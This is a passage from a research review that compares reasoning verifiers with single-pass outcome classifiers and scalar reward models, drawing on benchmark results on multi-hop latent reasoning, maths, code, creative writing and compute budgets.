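For the equations, the intermediate results appeared in the same order of layers with and without filler, but with filler they were spread over more positions. This matches the theory that filler adds width but not depth. The size of the gains also fits. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score on competition problems from 45% to 51%, while written reasoning raised it to about 91%.

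### Chains of facts

Arithmetic makes it hard to tell how many steps a model takes in sequence, because many operations can run in parallel. Questions that chain facts leave less room for parallel work. For example, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. This is a two-hop question because the model has to recall the atomic number before it can look up the winner.

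| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, counting to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, counting to 300 | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge does not explain this, at least for Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single hops right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason.

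The Gemini figures are less certain because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt gave it 20 examples, wrote the start of its reply, limited the reply to 20 tokens and counted any visible reasoning as a wrong answer. He estimated a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the results.

Models can also answer such questions without taking both hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name near "United States" so often that it can answer without working out the year. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Greenblatt chose facts with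 little connection to each other, and built the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules out memorised answers by training models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A model can therefore know two facts and still fail to chain them in one pass, depending on how it learned them.

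#### Why one more lookup is so costly

Greenblatt's most telling comparison is between adding two facts and using their sum. When the question asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time. When it asked for the element with that atomic number, accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two numbers can be recalled in parallel, but the element can't be looked up until the sum is ready. (The harder set leaves out questions about atomic numbers, so the facts differ slightly.)

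One likely reason is that a lookup has to happen in the right layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, describes failures in which the model finds the first fact too late, when few layers remain to find the second. Feeding the late result back into an earlier layer fixed some of these failures.

Putting the facts in the prompt also helps. When Greenblatt supplied a table for every hop and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. A reward model that receives reference material may therefore check longer chains than one that relies on memory.

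Subramani wrote 24 new prompts for Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and collected 540 answers from each. In four of the prompts, the model has to name an element from the number of letters in the name of an airport's namesake, and each version adds a step at the beginning.

| Where the question starts | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
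| The last capital down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

These prompts are among those Subramani found most instructive, not a random sample. He had just made them up, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

He assumes that Astra loops its layers, and suggests that looping helps by giving the model several chances to look up a fact. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, treated the looping as a rumour that month. If Astra does loop its layers, a reward model built on it might also have the extra depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to compare such designs by measuring the longest chain of computation that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token.

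A perfect score on a long chain of lookups doesn't show how many serial steps the model took. When all the links were in the prompt, Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, while GPT-5.5 scored 63% on the same 1,000 questions. But a model could do ten lookups in about four rounds by combining links in pairs, as in the shortcut for permutations.

### Accuracy by number of steps

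If depth is the obstacle, accuracy should fall as problems need more steps, and writing out the steps should prevent most of the drop. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on three models from 2024: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The test used 800 questions from each of four benchmarks and 164 programming tasks from a fifth, HumanEval. In one condition, the prompt asked for a direct answer and output was capped at 32 tokens (64 for the MATH benchmark and 256 for code). In the other, the model could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

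The larger Qwen model gave these results on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Steps | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with chain | MATH, direct | MATH, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 97.9% | 45.5% | 88.3% |
| 2–3 | 53.8% | 94.8% | 31.0% | 88.4% |
| 4–6 | 18.0% | 91.5% | 21.7% | 85.1% |
| 7 or more | 7.1% | 92.9% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

The last GSM8K row has only 14 problems. Kurtulush counted calculator steps for GSM8K and, for MATH, used the number of equations as a rough substitute. The paper reports a similar decline for code, but those figures are not reliable. They imply an overall direct accuracy of about 16%, while the paper's main results give 62.2%.

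Across all three models, a chain of thought added 54 to 68 points on the two maths benchmarks. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test knowledge, it added 0 to 4.6 points. Memorised answers may have raised the scores without a chain of thought there.

For maths, Kurtulush checked for memorisation with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The larger Qwen model's direct accuracy fell from 39.9% to 30.4%, so familiarity with the original problems may have helped it somewhat. But the benefit of a chain of thought grew from 53.9 to 59.8 points, which recalled answers cannot explain.

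In one case, a chain of thought clearly hurt, lowering the smaller Qwen model's HumanEval score from 74.4% to 45.7%, though it raised the larger model's from 62.2% to 85.4%. Kurtulush does not explain this. The test compares writing code directly with explaining it first, and both take many passes, since a 256-token program already gives the model plenty of room to write intermediate results.

The study cannot separate the effect of serial steps from that of the amount of computation, because a chain adds both. It also doesn't test Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem on composing functions, which inspired it. For the smaller Qwen model, Kurtulush calculates that the theorem guarantees failure only on prompts longer than about 10^(10³⁴) tokens.

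### From answering to judging

A model that can solve a problem in one pass can check an answer given without working by comparing it with its own. Suppose a reward model could solve 77% of a set of problems without writing out any reasoning, as Astra does, and accepted a response only if its answer matched the model's own. It would accept 77% of correct responses and reject all incorrect ones except the few that repeated its own mistakes.

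A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to check an answer to it. To confirm that x = 3 solves x³ + 2x = 33, a model only has to substitute 3 and get 27 + 6. When there are few possible answers, solving and checking are closely linked, because a perfect verifier could find the right answer by trying them all. But real verifiers can also be useful when they only estimate. In a follow-up analysis, Greenblatt found that when Gemini 3 Pro summed six recalled facts, its answer was within 10 of the right total 75% of the time. A typical total was about 288. A reward model with that ability could reject a claim of 400 but not one that was off by three.

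In the tests, language models get help that reward models usually don't, such as worked examples and repeated questions. A language model also takes several passes to write an answer of several tokens, whereas a reward model produces a score in one. But a reward model reads the whole response after the question, so it has extra positions to compute at even when the response contains no working. Developers could also add filler or a second copy of the question after the response. Greenblatt noted that filler had not yet been tested on questions such as "is this code correct".

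The training differs too, since a language model learns to answer from vast amounts of text, while an outcome classifier gets one label per response. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Its models had to trace one of several branches from its far end back to a shared starting point and name the first node after the start. Models trained only on the final answer managed a few steps. With the same training budget, models managed several times as many steps if an extra linear map had to predict each intermediate node from the last layer during training. The map was not needed afterwards.

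A reward model trained only on whether answers are right may therefore use much less of its serial capacity than the underlying language model could. Labels for intermediate results might recover some of that unused capacity, but He and colleagues point out that a model trained to reason internally still answers in one pass.

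## Measured gaps between outcome classifiers and reasoning verifiers

To compare an outcome classifier with a reasoning verifier fairly, researchers start both from the same language model, train them on the same solutions and have them score the same candidates. If serial depth explains the gap between the two, the gap should be wide when a response leaves out its working and narrow when it shows every step. The measurements only partly fit this prediction. Reasoning helps most in maths, even when responses show their steps, and surprisingly little with code.

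### Separating the format from the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues made the first clear comparison in 2024. They trained three models from Gemma, a family of open Google models: an outcome classifier, a direct verifier that answers only "Yes" or "No", and a reasoning verifier. The first two differ, in principle, only in output format, and the third adds reasoning.

The format made little difference, as the direct verifier did about as well as the classifier or slightly better. Theory suggests this result, since both apply a linear map to the last vector of a single pass. The slight advantage may come from extra training. Zhang and colleagues also trained the direct and reasoning verifiers, but not the classifier, to write correct solutions, and this improved their verification on every task.

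Adding reasoning helped much more. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% alone and 93.4% when the reasoning verifier chose among its solutions. On the harder MATH benchmark, the same verifier raised the success rate from 28% to 44.6% with 32 candidates per problem, although it was trained only on grade-school problems. With about five candidates, it matched the classifier's result with 32.

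Those increases start from the policy's unaided accuracy, so they include the benefit of having many candidates to choose from. On four maths tests from MMLU, the results also show how much of the increase a classifier provides:

| MMLU test | Policy alone | Outcome classifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
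| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a trained verifier of either kind. The extra gain from reasoning grows with difficulty, from half a point to 3.5 points. However, the last two tests have only 100 questions each, so their gaps amount to three or four questions.

The advantage was especially large on two artificial tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically. The verifiers trained on lists of two to four words and were tested on lists of five or six. The reasoning verifier raised the policy's average success rate from 5% to 45.3%, nearly as high as a perfect verifier would have.

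The circuit limit cannot explain this result, because both tasks are in AC0 and the lists are tiny. A verifier can check each letter separately, and whether each pair of neighbouring words is in order. But a model reads words as tokens, not letters, and the written analyses spelled the words out before checking them. They also followed a procedure that works for lists of any length.

A classifier can miss a unit error even in a short solution with every step on the page, as one of the school problems shows. Carol spends four hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the question is what percentage of her time went on editing. The solution correctly adds up 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 instead of 1.5 by 7.5, and answers 12% instead of 20%. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.84 and the reasoning verifier gave it 0.25. The verifier's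 verdict can be correct even when its analysis is unsound. In the analysis that Zhang and colleagues print, it finds the mistake with the units, but it also marks the correct sum of 7.5 hours as wrong and then repeats the same sum.

The reasoning verifier also had richer training data than the classifier, which learned from the labels alone. For the two artificial tasks, the verifier trained on flawless analyses written by a program. For school maths, it trained on analyses that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote when given another solution that reached the right answer. Verifiers trained on analyses written without that help did clearly worse.

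### Worked solutions in fourteen subjects

Most early comparisons used maths. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) extended them to MMLU-Pro, which has ten-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history, engineering and psychology. They trained an outcome classifier, a process reward model and two reasoning verifiers, all from the same 14-billion-parameter model. One verifier judges the whole solution. The other judges each step and stops at the first error, a design that Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2025 as ThinkPRM.

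Five policies each wrote 16 solutions per question, with reasoning. The table shows how often each verifier's top choice was correct. The last column shows how often at least one of the 16 solutions was correct.

| Policy | Majority vote | Outcome classifier | Process reward model | Reasoning, whole solution | Reasoning, step by step | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
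| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |

The verifier that reasons about the whole solution beats the classifier by two to five points for every policy, and it does not fall notably behind in any of the 14 subjects. With the strongest policy, the classifier barely improves on a majority vote, while the reasoning verifier improves on it by four points. Both still fall far short of a perfect verifier, which for Llama-3.1-8B would add another 16 points to the reasoning verifier's result, about three times its lead over the classifier.

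Both reasoning verifiers also did much better than both single-pass models on medical questions from MedQA and legal questions from LEXam, although the verifiers had not trained on either exam.

Lee, Lee and colleagues also tested whether the outcome verifiers use the written steps or only recognise right answers to familiar questions. They took maths solutions that contain a mistake but reach the right answer, and replaced every step except the last with steps from other solutions. Performance dropped sharply for both the classifier and the reasoning verifier, and more sharply for larger models. So a single pass uses the written steps, which is consistent with the circuit argument.

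Theory also suggests that longer solutions should not particularly disadvantage the classifier, as long as they include the steps. The results are consistent with this. Across the 14 subjects, the classifier and the reasoning verifier both tended to improve more over a majority vote in subjects with longer solutions (correlations of 0.32 and 0.40, respectively). But 14 subjects is a small sample, and the subjects differ in much more than solution length.

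This comparison is better controlled than most, but it still favours the reasoning verifier in two ways. The verifier was trained on analyses from QwQ-32B, a larger model already trained to reason, and its score is an average over ten analyses. The verifier also took more than 100 times as long per solution. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) instead compares the two kinds of verifier at equal compute.

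### Reasoning about every step

The step-by-step verifier in the table also writes an analysis, yet it does worse than the outcome classifier for three of the five policies. Lee, Lee and colleagues trace this to two causes. One is that a verifier that stops at the first error rejects any solution with a wrong step, even if the solution later recovers. In ProcessBench, the benchmark for finding the first error, 15.3% of the maths solutions contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Such solutions count as correct in this comparison because the labels depend only on the final answer, but they would not under a stricter definition.

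The other cause is the training data. A larger model labelled the steps, and the researchers kept an analysis only if its step verdicts agreed with those labels. This filter kept only 28% of the solutions, compared with 51% for the verifier that judges solutions as a whole, and it removed long solutions most often. The step-by-step verifier was therefore trained on few long solutions like those it later had to judge. In maths, where people had labelled the steps, it almost matched the other reasoning verifier.

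*ScalePRM* reports another case in which written reasons did not help. It compares three verifiers trained from one 14-billion-parameter model on the same 8,000 maths problems, with eight solutions each. One outputs only a verdict on the whole solution. The other two are the process models described earlier, which judge every step, one without an explanation and one with.

On ProcessBench, the verifier without explanations scored 67.5 and the one with explanations scored 65.7. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct and on faulty solutions. The verifier without explanations also scored higher with four other ways of producing the training labels. When a solution shows its steps, a one-word verdict on each step can evidently be enough, and writing an explanation can introduce a mistake or overturn a correct first judgement.

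The ranking changed when the researchers used the verifiers' final verdicts as the reward for training a policy. Averaged over MATH-500 and two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the policy reached 33.5% with the verdict-only verifier, 34.0% with step verdicts and 41.1% with explanations, compared with 29.7% with a random reward.

The size of that advantage is uncertain. In the paper's table of final results, the policy trained with step verdicts averages 42.1% on the same three tests and the one trained with explanations averages 45.1%, a gap of three points instead of seven. On each AIME, the difference is one question out of 30.

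### Maths, code and other domains

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how the gap varies by domain. It trains several reward models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 43,000 examples of conversation, maths, science, code and safety. One is a scalar reward model. Another, trained by reinforcement learning to rank candidate responses correctly, writes an analysis of all the candidates and then scores each from 0 to 10.

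A third model, LatentRM, also writes an analysis, but its scores come from a linear map applied to the model's hidden vectors just before each written score. It is a scalar reward model with its own chain of thought as extra input, so it shows what reasoning adds when the scoring method stays the same.

The researchers tested all of them on two benchmarks not used in training. RM-Bench has about 4,000 pairs of subtly different responses, and PPE Correctness has 2,500 hard prompts whose answers can be checked. The figures show how often each model preferred the better response of a pair, so guessing would give 50%. "Prompted" is the original model, which reasons before scoring but was not trained as a judge.

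| Domain (test) | Scalar | Prompted | Trained, written score | Analysis, then linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 71.1% | 85.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Maths (MATH) | 76.1% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 92.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.0% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 58.4% | 61.7% | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 65.0% | 65.5% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| Code (MBPP+) | 59.5% | 56.9% | 50.0% | 61.6% |
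| Chat (RM-Bench) | 71.9% | 69.6% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Safety (RM-Bench) | 94.8% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| Following instructions | 64.1% | 53.2% | 52.3% | 55.4% |

The gap is by far the largest in maths, where the prompted model, with no training as a judge, beats the trained scalar model by about 13 points on both tests. The responses usually include working, so a single pass could in theory check much of it, but small models evidently don't learn to do this from this amount of data.

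#### Programs

The results depart furthest from theory on code. Predicting what a program will do is among the tasks that most need serial steps, yet reasoning adds less than two points on the RM-Bench code pairs. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, the trained model with written scores performs at chance, almost ten points below the scalar model.

These results don't contradict the theorems, because a four-billion-parameter model may reason far less reliably than the best possible weights would allow. One wrong line in tracing a loop makes the rest of the trace wrong. The analysis also had to cover all the candidates within 8,192 tokens. A scalar model can often predict whether a short program works from familiar patterns, without tracing it.

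#### Knowledge

Reasoning cannot supply missing facts, but the analyses for MMLU and GPQA must still have contained useful evidence that the written scores did not reflect. The model with written scores beats the scalar model by only two points on MMLU and less than one on GPQA. The linear map raises that advantage to 9.6 points on MMLU and 11.6 on GPQA.

Much of this extra gain comes from the linear map. Lee, Bai and colleagues also trained a version that keeps the written-score model's goal for the analysis and changes only the scoring. It reached 69.3% on GPQA and 61.3% on MBPP+, close to LatentRM on both. How a verifier expresses its score can therefore matter a great deal, which Zhang and colleagues' results would not suggest. However, their reasoning verifier used the probability of "Yes" as its score, which can express smaller differences in confidence than a number written to one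 decimal place.

Neither benchmark isolates plain factual claims. Many GPQA questions need calculation as well as recall, so an improvement there doesn't show that reasoning helps when a question needs only recall.

#### Instructions and style

The scalar model is clearly best at judging whether a response follows instructions. The prompts in this part of PPE use instructions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words, using a keyword three times or avoiding commas. Checking them requires counting and searching, which a single pass can do in parallel. A model that reasons in words has to count in words or estimate. The linear map recovers only three of the twelve points lost. The instruction-following result fits the theory better than any other in the table, although nobody tested the explanation directly.

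Style poses a different problem because a verifier may reward it. In the easy part of RM-Bench, the correct response is also the longer or better formatted one, and in the hard part the incorrect response is. The scalar model falls from 86.7% on the easy pairs to 61.6% on the hard ones, the reasoning model with written scores from 86.2% to 75.9%, and LatentRM from 83.5% to 81.3%. Reasoning gives no advantage on the easy pairs, but it makes the verifier less likely to be misled by style on the hard ones.

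#### Familiar and unfamiliar data

On test examples from the same sources as the training data, however, the scalar model beats the one with written scores in all five domains, even in maths, where its Kendall's τ is 0.61 against 0.54. Kendall's τ is 1 when a model ranks the candidates exactly as the labels do and 0 when its ranking is unrelated to them. LatentRM beats the scalar model in four of the five domains but loses in safety (0.85 against 0.93). A benchmark that resembles the training data can therefore make a scalar model look better than it will be on other data.

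Lee, Bai and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so gaps of a point or two in the table mean little. The scalar model takes one response at a time, whereas the others take all the candidates together, so some of their advantage may come from comparing answers rather than from reasoning.

### Comparing candidates and shortened solutions

In *GenSelect*, Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) give an idea of how much comparison can add. They had QwQ-32B write 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems from 2024 and 2025. The verifiers read summaries of the solutions, not the full chains of thought, so they had to judge work with many steps missing.

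| Way of choosing the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters | 66.8% |
| Majority vote | 68.4% |
| QwQ-32B, judging each solution separately | 69.1% |
| QwQ-32B, comparing up to 16 solutions at a time | 72.1% |
| The same comparison eight times, then a vote | 73.4% |
| Perfect choice | 85.2% |

When the same model judged solutions separately, it beat a majority vote by only about two problems out of 256. It gained three points when it compared the solutions instead.

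The scalar model did worse than the majority vote even though it had more than twice as many parameters as QwQ. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between its training data and QwQ's solutions, and note that scalar models tend to fall behind voting as the number of candidates grows. The two verifiers come from different base models, so the 2.3-point gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning alone. QwQ also had no special training as a verifier, and a reasoning model with that training might have done better.

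Theory predicts the widest gap for bare answers, and the closest these experiments come to that case is summaries. Policies now nearly always show some working, so researchers who study realistic verifiers rarely have reason to remove it. He and colleagues' work on permutations is still the most direct evidence on missing steps.

There is also little evidence on proofs. Toshniwal and colleagues left proof problems out of their set. Zhang and colleagues labelled solutions by the final answer, as did Lee, Lee and colleagues, and a proof doesn't have one.

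### Judging stories

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that reasoning made judges of creative writing more accurate on a fixed test, even though creative writing has no correct answer to work out. The data were pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt. A reference model with 32 billion parameters, trained to predict which story had received more votes, agreed with the votes 79% of the time. It then labelled pairs for training ten smaller judges, two at each of five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, one judge named the better story immediately and the other reasoned first.

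At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference model more often, but its advantage depended on how the researchers trained it. With four billion parameters, the untrained reasoning judge agreed 60.0% of the time. Training it to imitate a larger model's analyses raised agreement to only 64.7%, whereas reinforcement learning on the verdicts raised it to 83.2%. Fein and colleagues, who assembled the story pairs, had found that chain-of-thought reasoning can make models worse at judging creative writing.

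The ranking reversed when the judges' preferences guided policy training. In seven of eight settings, the policy trained with the judge that answers immediately reached a higher peak rating from the reference model. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two in three comparisons.

The reasoning may not be the cause of this. The two kinds of judge were trained by different methods, with the one that answers at once trained directly on the labels. The reference model also answers at once and belongs to the same model family, so it may share that judge's biases. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from the judge that answers at once in 42 of 80 cases, which is indistinguishable from chance.

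### Scores of separately trained reward models

Developers have released many reasoning reward models since 2025. V and colleagues list Heimdall, ThinkPRM and J1 among those built on models that already reason at length. RM-R1 and J1 use reinforcement learning to train the reasoning, and DeepSeek-GRM writes its own grading principles before it critiques a response.

Older benchmarks can no longer separate the best models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists scalar models that score between 90% and 95% on RewardBench, long the most widely used test. The same models score between 63% and 73% on JudgeBench, which has hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, each with a pair of responses, one of them objectively wrong.

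On RM-Bench, published scores from *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* and from Lee, Bai and colleagues put the strongest models of each kind almost level:

| Model | Reasons before scoring | Parameters | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | No | 27 billion | 70.0% |
| SteerLM-RM | No | 70 billion | 72.2% |
| RM-R1 | Yes | 14 billion | 76.1% |
| PaTaRM | Yes | 8 billion | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | No | 8 billion | 82.6% |
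| J1 | Yes | 70 billion | 82.7% |
| LatentRM | Yes | 4 billion | 82.8% |

The best scalar model in this table matches reasoning models, although the controlled experiment with Qwen3-4B found a clear advantage for reasoning on the same benchmark. The table's scores don't isolate the effect of reasoning because the models also differ in their training data and base models.

Even the ranking is uncertain, because results for the same model vary between papers. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* reports that the previous-generation Skywork model with eight billion parameters scores 72.1% on RM-Bench, while Lee, Bai and colleagues report 64.7%. This 7.4-point difference is larger than the 5.6 points by which reasoning with written scores beat the scalar model in their controlled test.

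## What explains the gap

A reasoning verifier usually judges solutions better than an outcome classifier built from the same model. One explanation is limited expressivity: checking some responses takes more serial work than a single pass can do. If that is the cause, three things should follow:

1. The gap grows with the amount of serial work that the response leaves out.
2. The gap shrinks when the response writes its steps out.
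3. Where serial work is missing, the gap survives more training data and larger models, as long as the number of layers stays about the same.

The third prediction is the most useful, because most other causes of a gap should fade with better data or a larger model.

### Four rival explanations

A reasoning verifier has more serial depth than a single-pass verifier, but it also does far more arithmetic, since each token it writes takes about as much compute as a token it reads. A single-pass verifier might do as well if it used the same amount of compute on more parameters or on filler tokens.

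Pretraining may also explain the gap. Language models learn to solve problems by writing, so a verifier that writes can use those skills at once, while a scalar model has to learn from its labels how to turn the last vector into a score. Keeping the original output map is not enough to close the gap, since the verifier in *Generative Verifiers* that answered "Yes" or "No" directly did little better than the classifier. The model may have learned its checking procedures only in written form, and may never have learned to carry them out without writing, even where its layers could.

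The training signal differs too. A verifier that learns by imitating written analyses gets a target for every token instead of one label per response. With reinforcement learning, it can generate many analyses of the same response, and training reinforces those that end in the right verdict.

Finally, many reasoning verifiers average over several analyses, which reduces noise without adding depth. This averaging seems to explain little of the gap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for the reasoning model J1 on PPE Correctness, where a majority vote over 32 samples raises accuracy from 72.9% to 73.7% for the 70-billion-parameter version and from 59.2% to 61.9% for the eight-billion-parameter version.

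A gap can also arise between two models that each use a single pass. Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The explicit models were usually more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses. The implicit models, which compute reward from the probabilities of individual tokens, relied more on the exact wording.

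### Equal budgets: single passes against Heimdall

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues compared a single-pass verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to Heimdall, a reasoning verifier with 32 billion. They held total compute equal, counting both writing and judging the solutions. Another 32-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and the single-pass verifier read only the final write-up, not the reasoning before it.

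Used alone for best-of-N, the single-pass verifier did worse than a majority vote on three of four benchmarks. It was more useful in combination with a vote. One such hybrid chooses the answer a with the highest value of

r̄(a) − α · ln N / (n(a) + 1),

where r̄(a) is the average score of the solutions that give this answer, n(a) is their number, N is the number of all solutions and α is 0.5. With 32 solutions, an answer that appears once loses 0.87, while one that appears 15 times loses only 0.11. A single solution with a mistakenly high score therefore rarely wins.

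| Choosing among 32 solutions | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First solution only | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Single-pass verifier, best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Single-pass verifier with the vote | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Writing 32 solutions to a problem from AIME 2025 took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs (floating-point operations). Scoring them in single passes added 2%. One Heimdall analysis per solution took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, more than writing the solutions. On one GPU, the single passes took 1.7 seconds and two rounds of Heimdall took 57 minutes.

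With one Heimdall analysis per solution, the single-pass hybrid did better at every budget tested, up to 128 candidates. Heimdall did best with two analyses per solution, but the hybrid still did better below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 22.5 minutes per problem. Above that, Heimdall began to do better. A budget of 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs is enough for about 34 candidates with single-pass scores, but only about nine with two Heimdall analyses each.

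The hybrid led by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and by 2.5 points at 10¹⁶. The paper's headline figure is a lead of 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes. By the paper's timings, Heimdall can judge only one or two candidates in that time, so it has almost nothing to choose from, while the hybrid can choose from about 17. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall can judge four, the lead is 2.8 points.

The experiment is useful for deciding how to spend a limited budget, but it is weak evidence about what causes the gap. The single-pass system wins at low budgets because it has more candidates, not because it judges each one better. The two verifiers also differ in size and training, so Heimdall's advantage at high budgets may not come from serial depth.

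### When verification is worth its cost

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether a reasoning verifier is worth using at all when the same compute could produce more solutions for a vote. In their experiments, the same language model, sometimes with extra training as a verifier, writes and judges the solutions. If writing one solution costs 1, then S solutions with V analyses each cost

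S · (1 + λV),

where λ is the length of an analysis relative to a solution. With λ = 2 and 32 analyses, each candidate costs 65 times as much as one that only takes part in a vote.

| Model and benchmark | Compute to match the best vote | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify (MATH) | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to verify (AIME 2024) | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
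| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to verify (MATH) | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted (MATH) | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted (GPQA) | Not reported | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted (AIME 2025) | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The smaller gains are uncertain. The MATH results come from 128 problems and the GPQA results from 64, so gains of 1.7% and 2.5% are about two problems each. On the hardest MATH problems, however, the verifier improved on the vote by up to a relative 30%.

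These results count slightly against the idea that reasoning verifiers do better only because they use more compute. Beyond about 128 solutions, more parallel compute stopped improving the vote, but reasoning about the solutions still helped. Training also matters, since a verifier trained on analyses by GPT-4o needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same success rate, although both reasoned in writing. But the experiment doesn't measure the gap between reasoning and single-pass verifiers, because a vote is not a single-pass verifier.

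### One model, with and without reasoning

Some models can answer either directly or after reasoning, so the two modes can be compared using identical weights. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) had Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters choose the better of two responses. The models had no specific training as judges, so neither a new scalar head nor richer judging labels can explain the differences between the modes.

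Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. It helped little with safety and knowledge, and sometimes made results worse there, in some cases by bringing in irrelevant considerations. The researchers also trained a small network to select when to use reasoning. On data like its training data, this approach was at least as accurate as reasoning every time, with about half the compute, so many of the comparisons didn't need reasoning.

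*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tests the compute and averaging explanations more directly, using Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. Reasoning raised accuracy by about ten points for less than twice the FLOPs. Giving the non-reasoning judge worked examples took more than eight times the FLOPs and raised accuracy only modestly. Combining several of its verdicts did not close the gap either. Extra compute therefore helped much more when it was used for reasoning than for reading a longer prompt.

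These tests don't rule out learned skills as an explanation. Qwen3 learned to reason in writing largely on maths and code, which are also the areas where reasoning most improved its judgements. Limited expressivity would also produce this pattern, because maths and code often need serial work.

In one case, the gap changed with the task even though the verifier stayed the same. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preferences, both from Llama-3.2-3B. The generative model was much better at ranking responses but only slightly better as a reward for training a policy. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which teaches the generative model to name the better response rather than grade responses on a scale.

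### How far better training takes a scalar model

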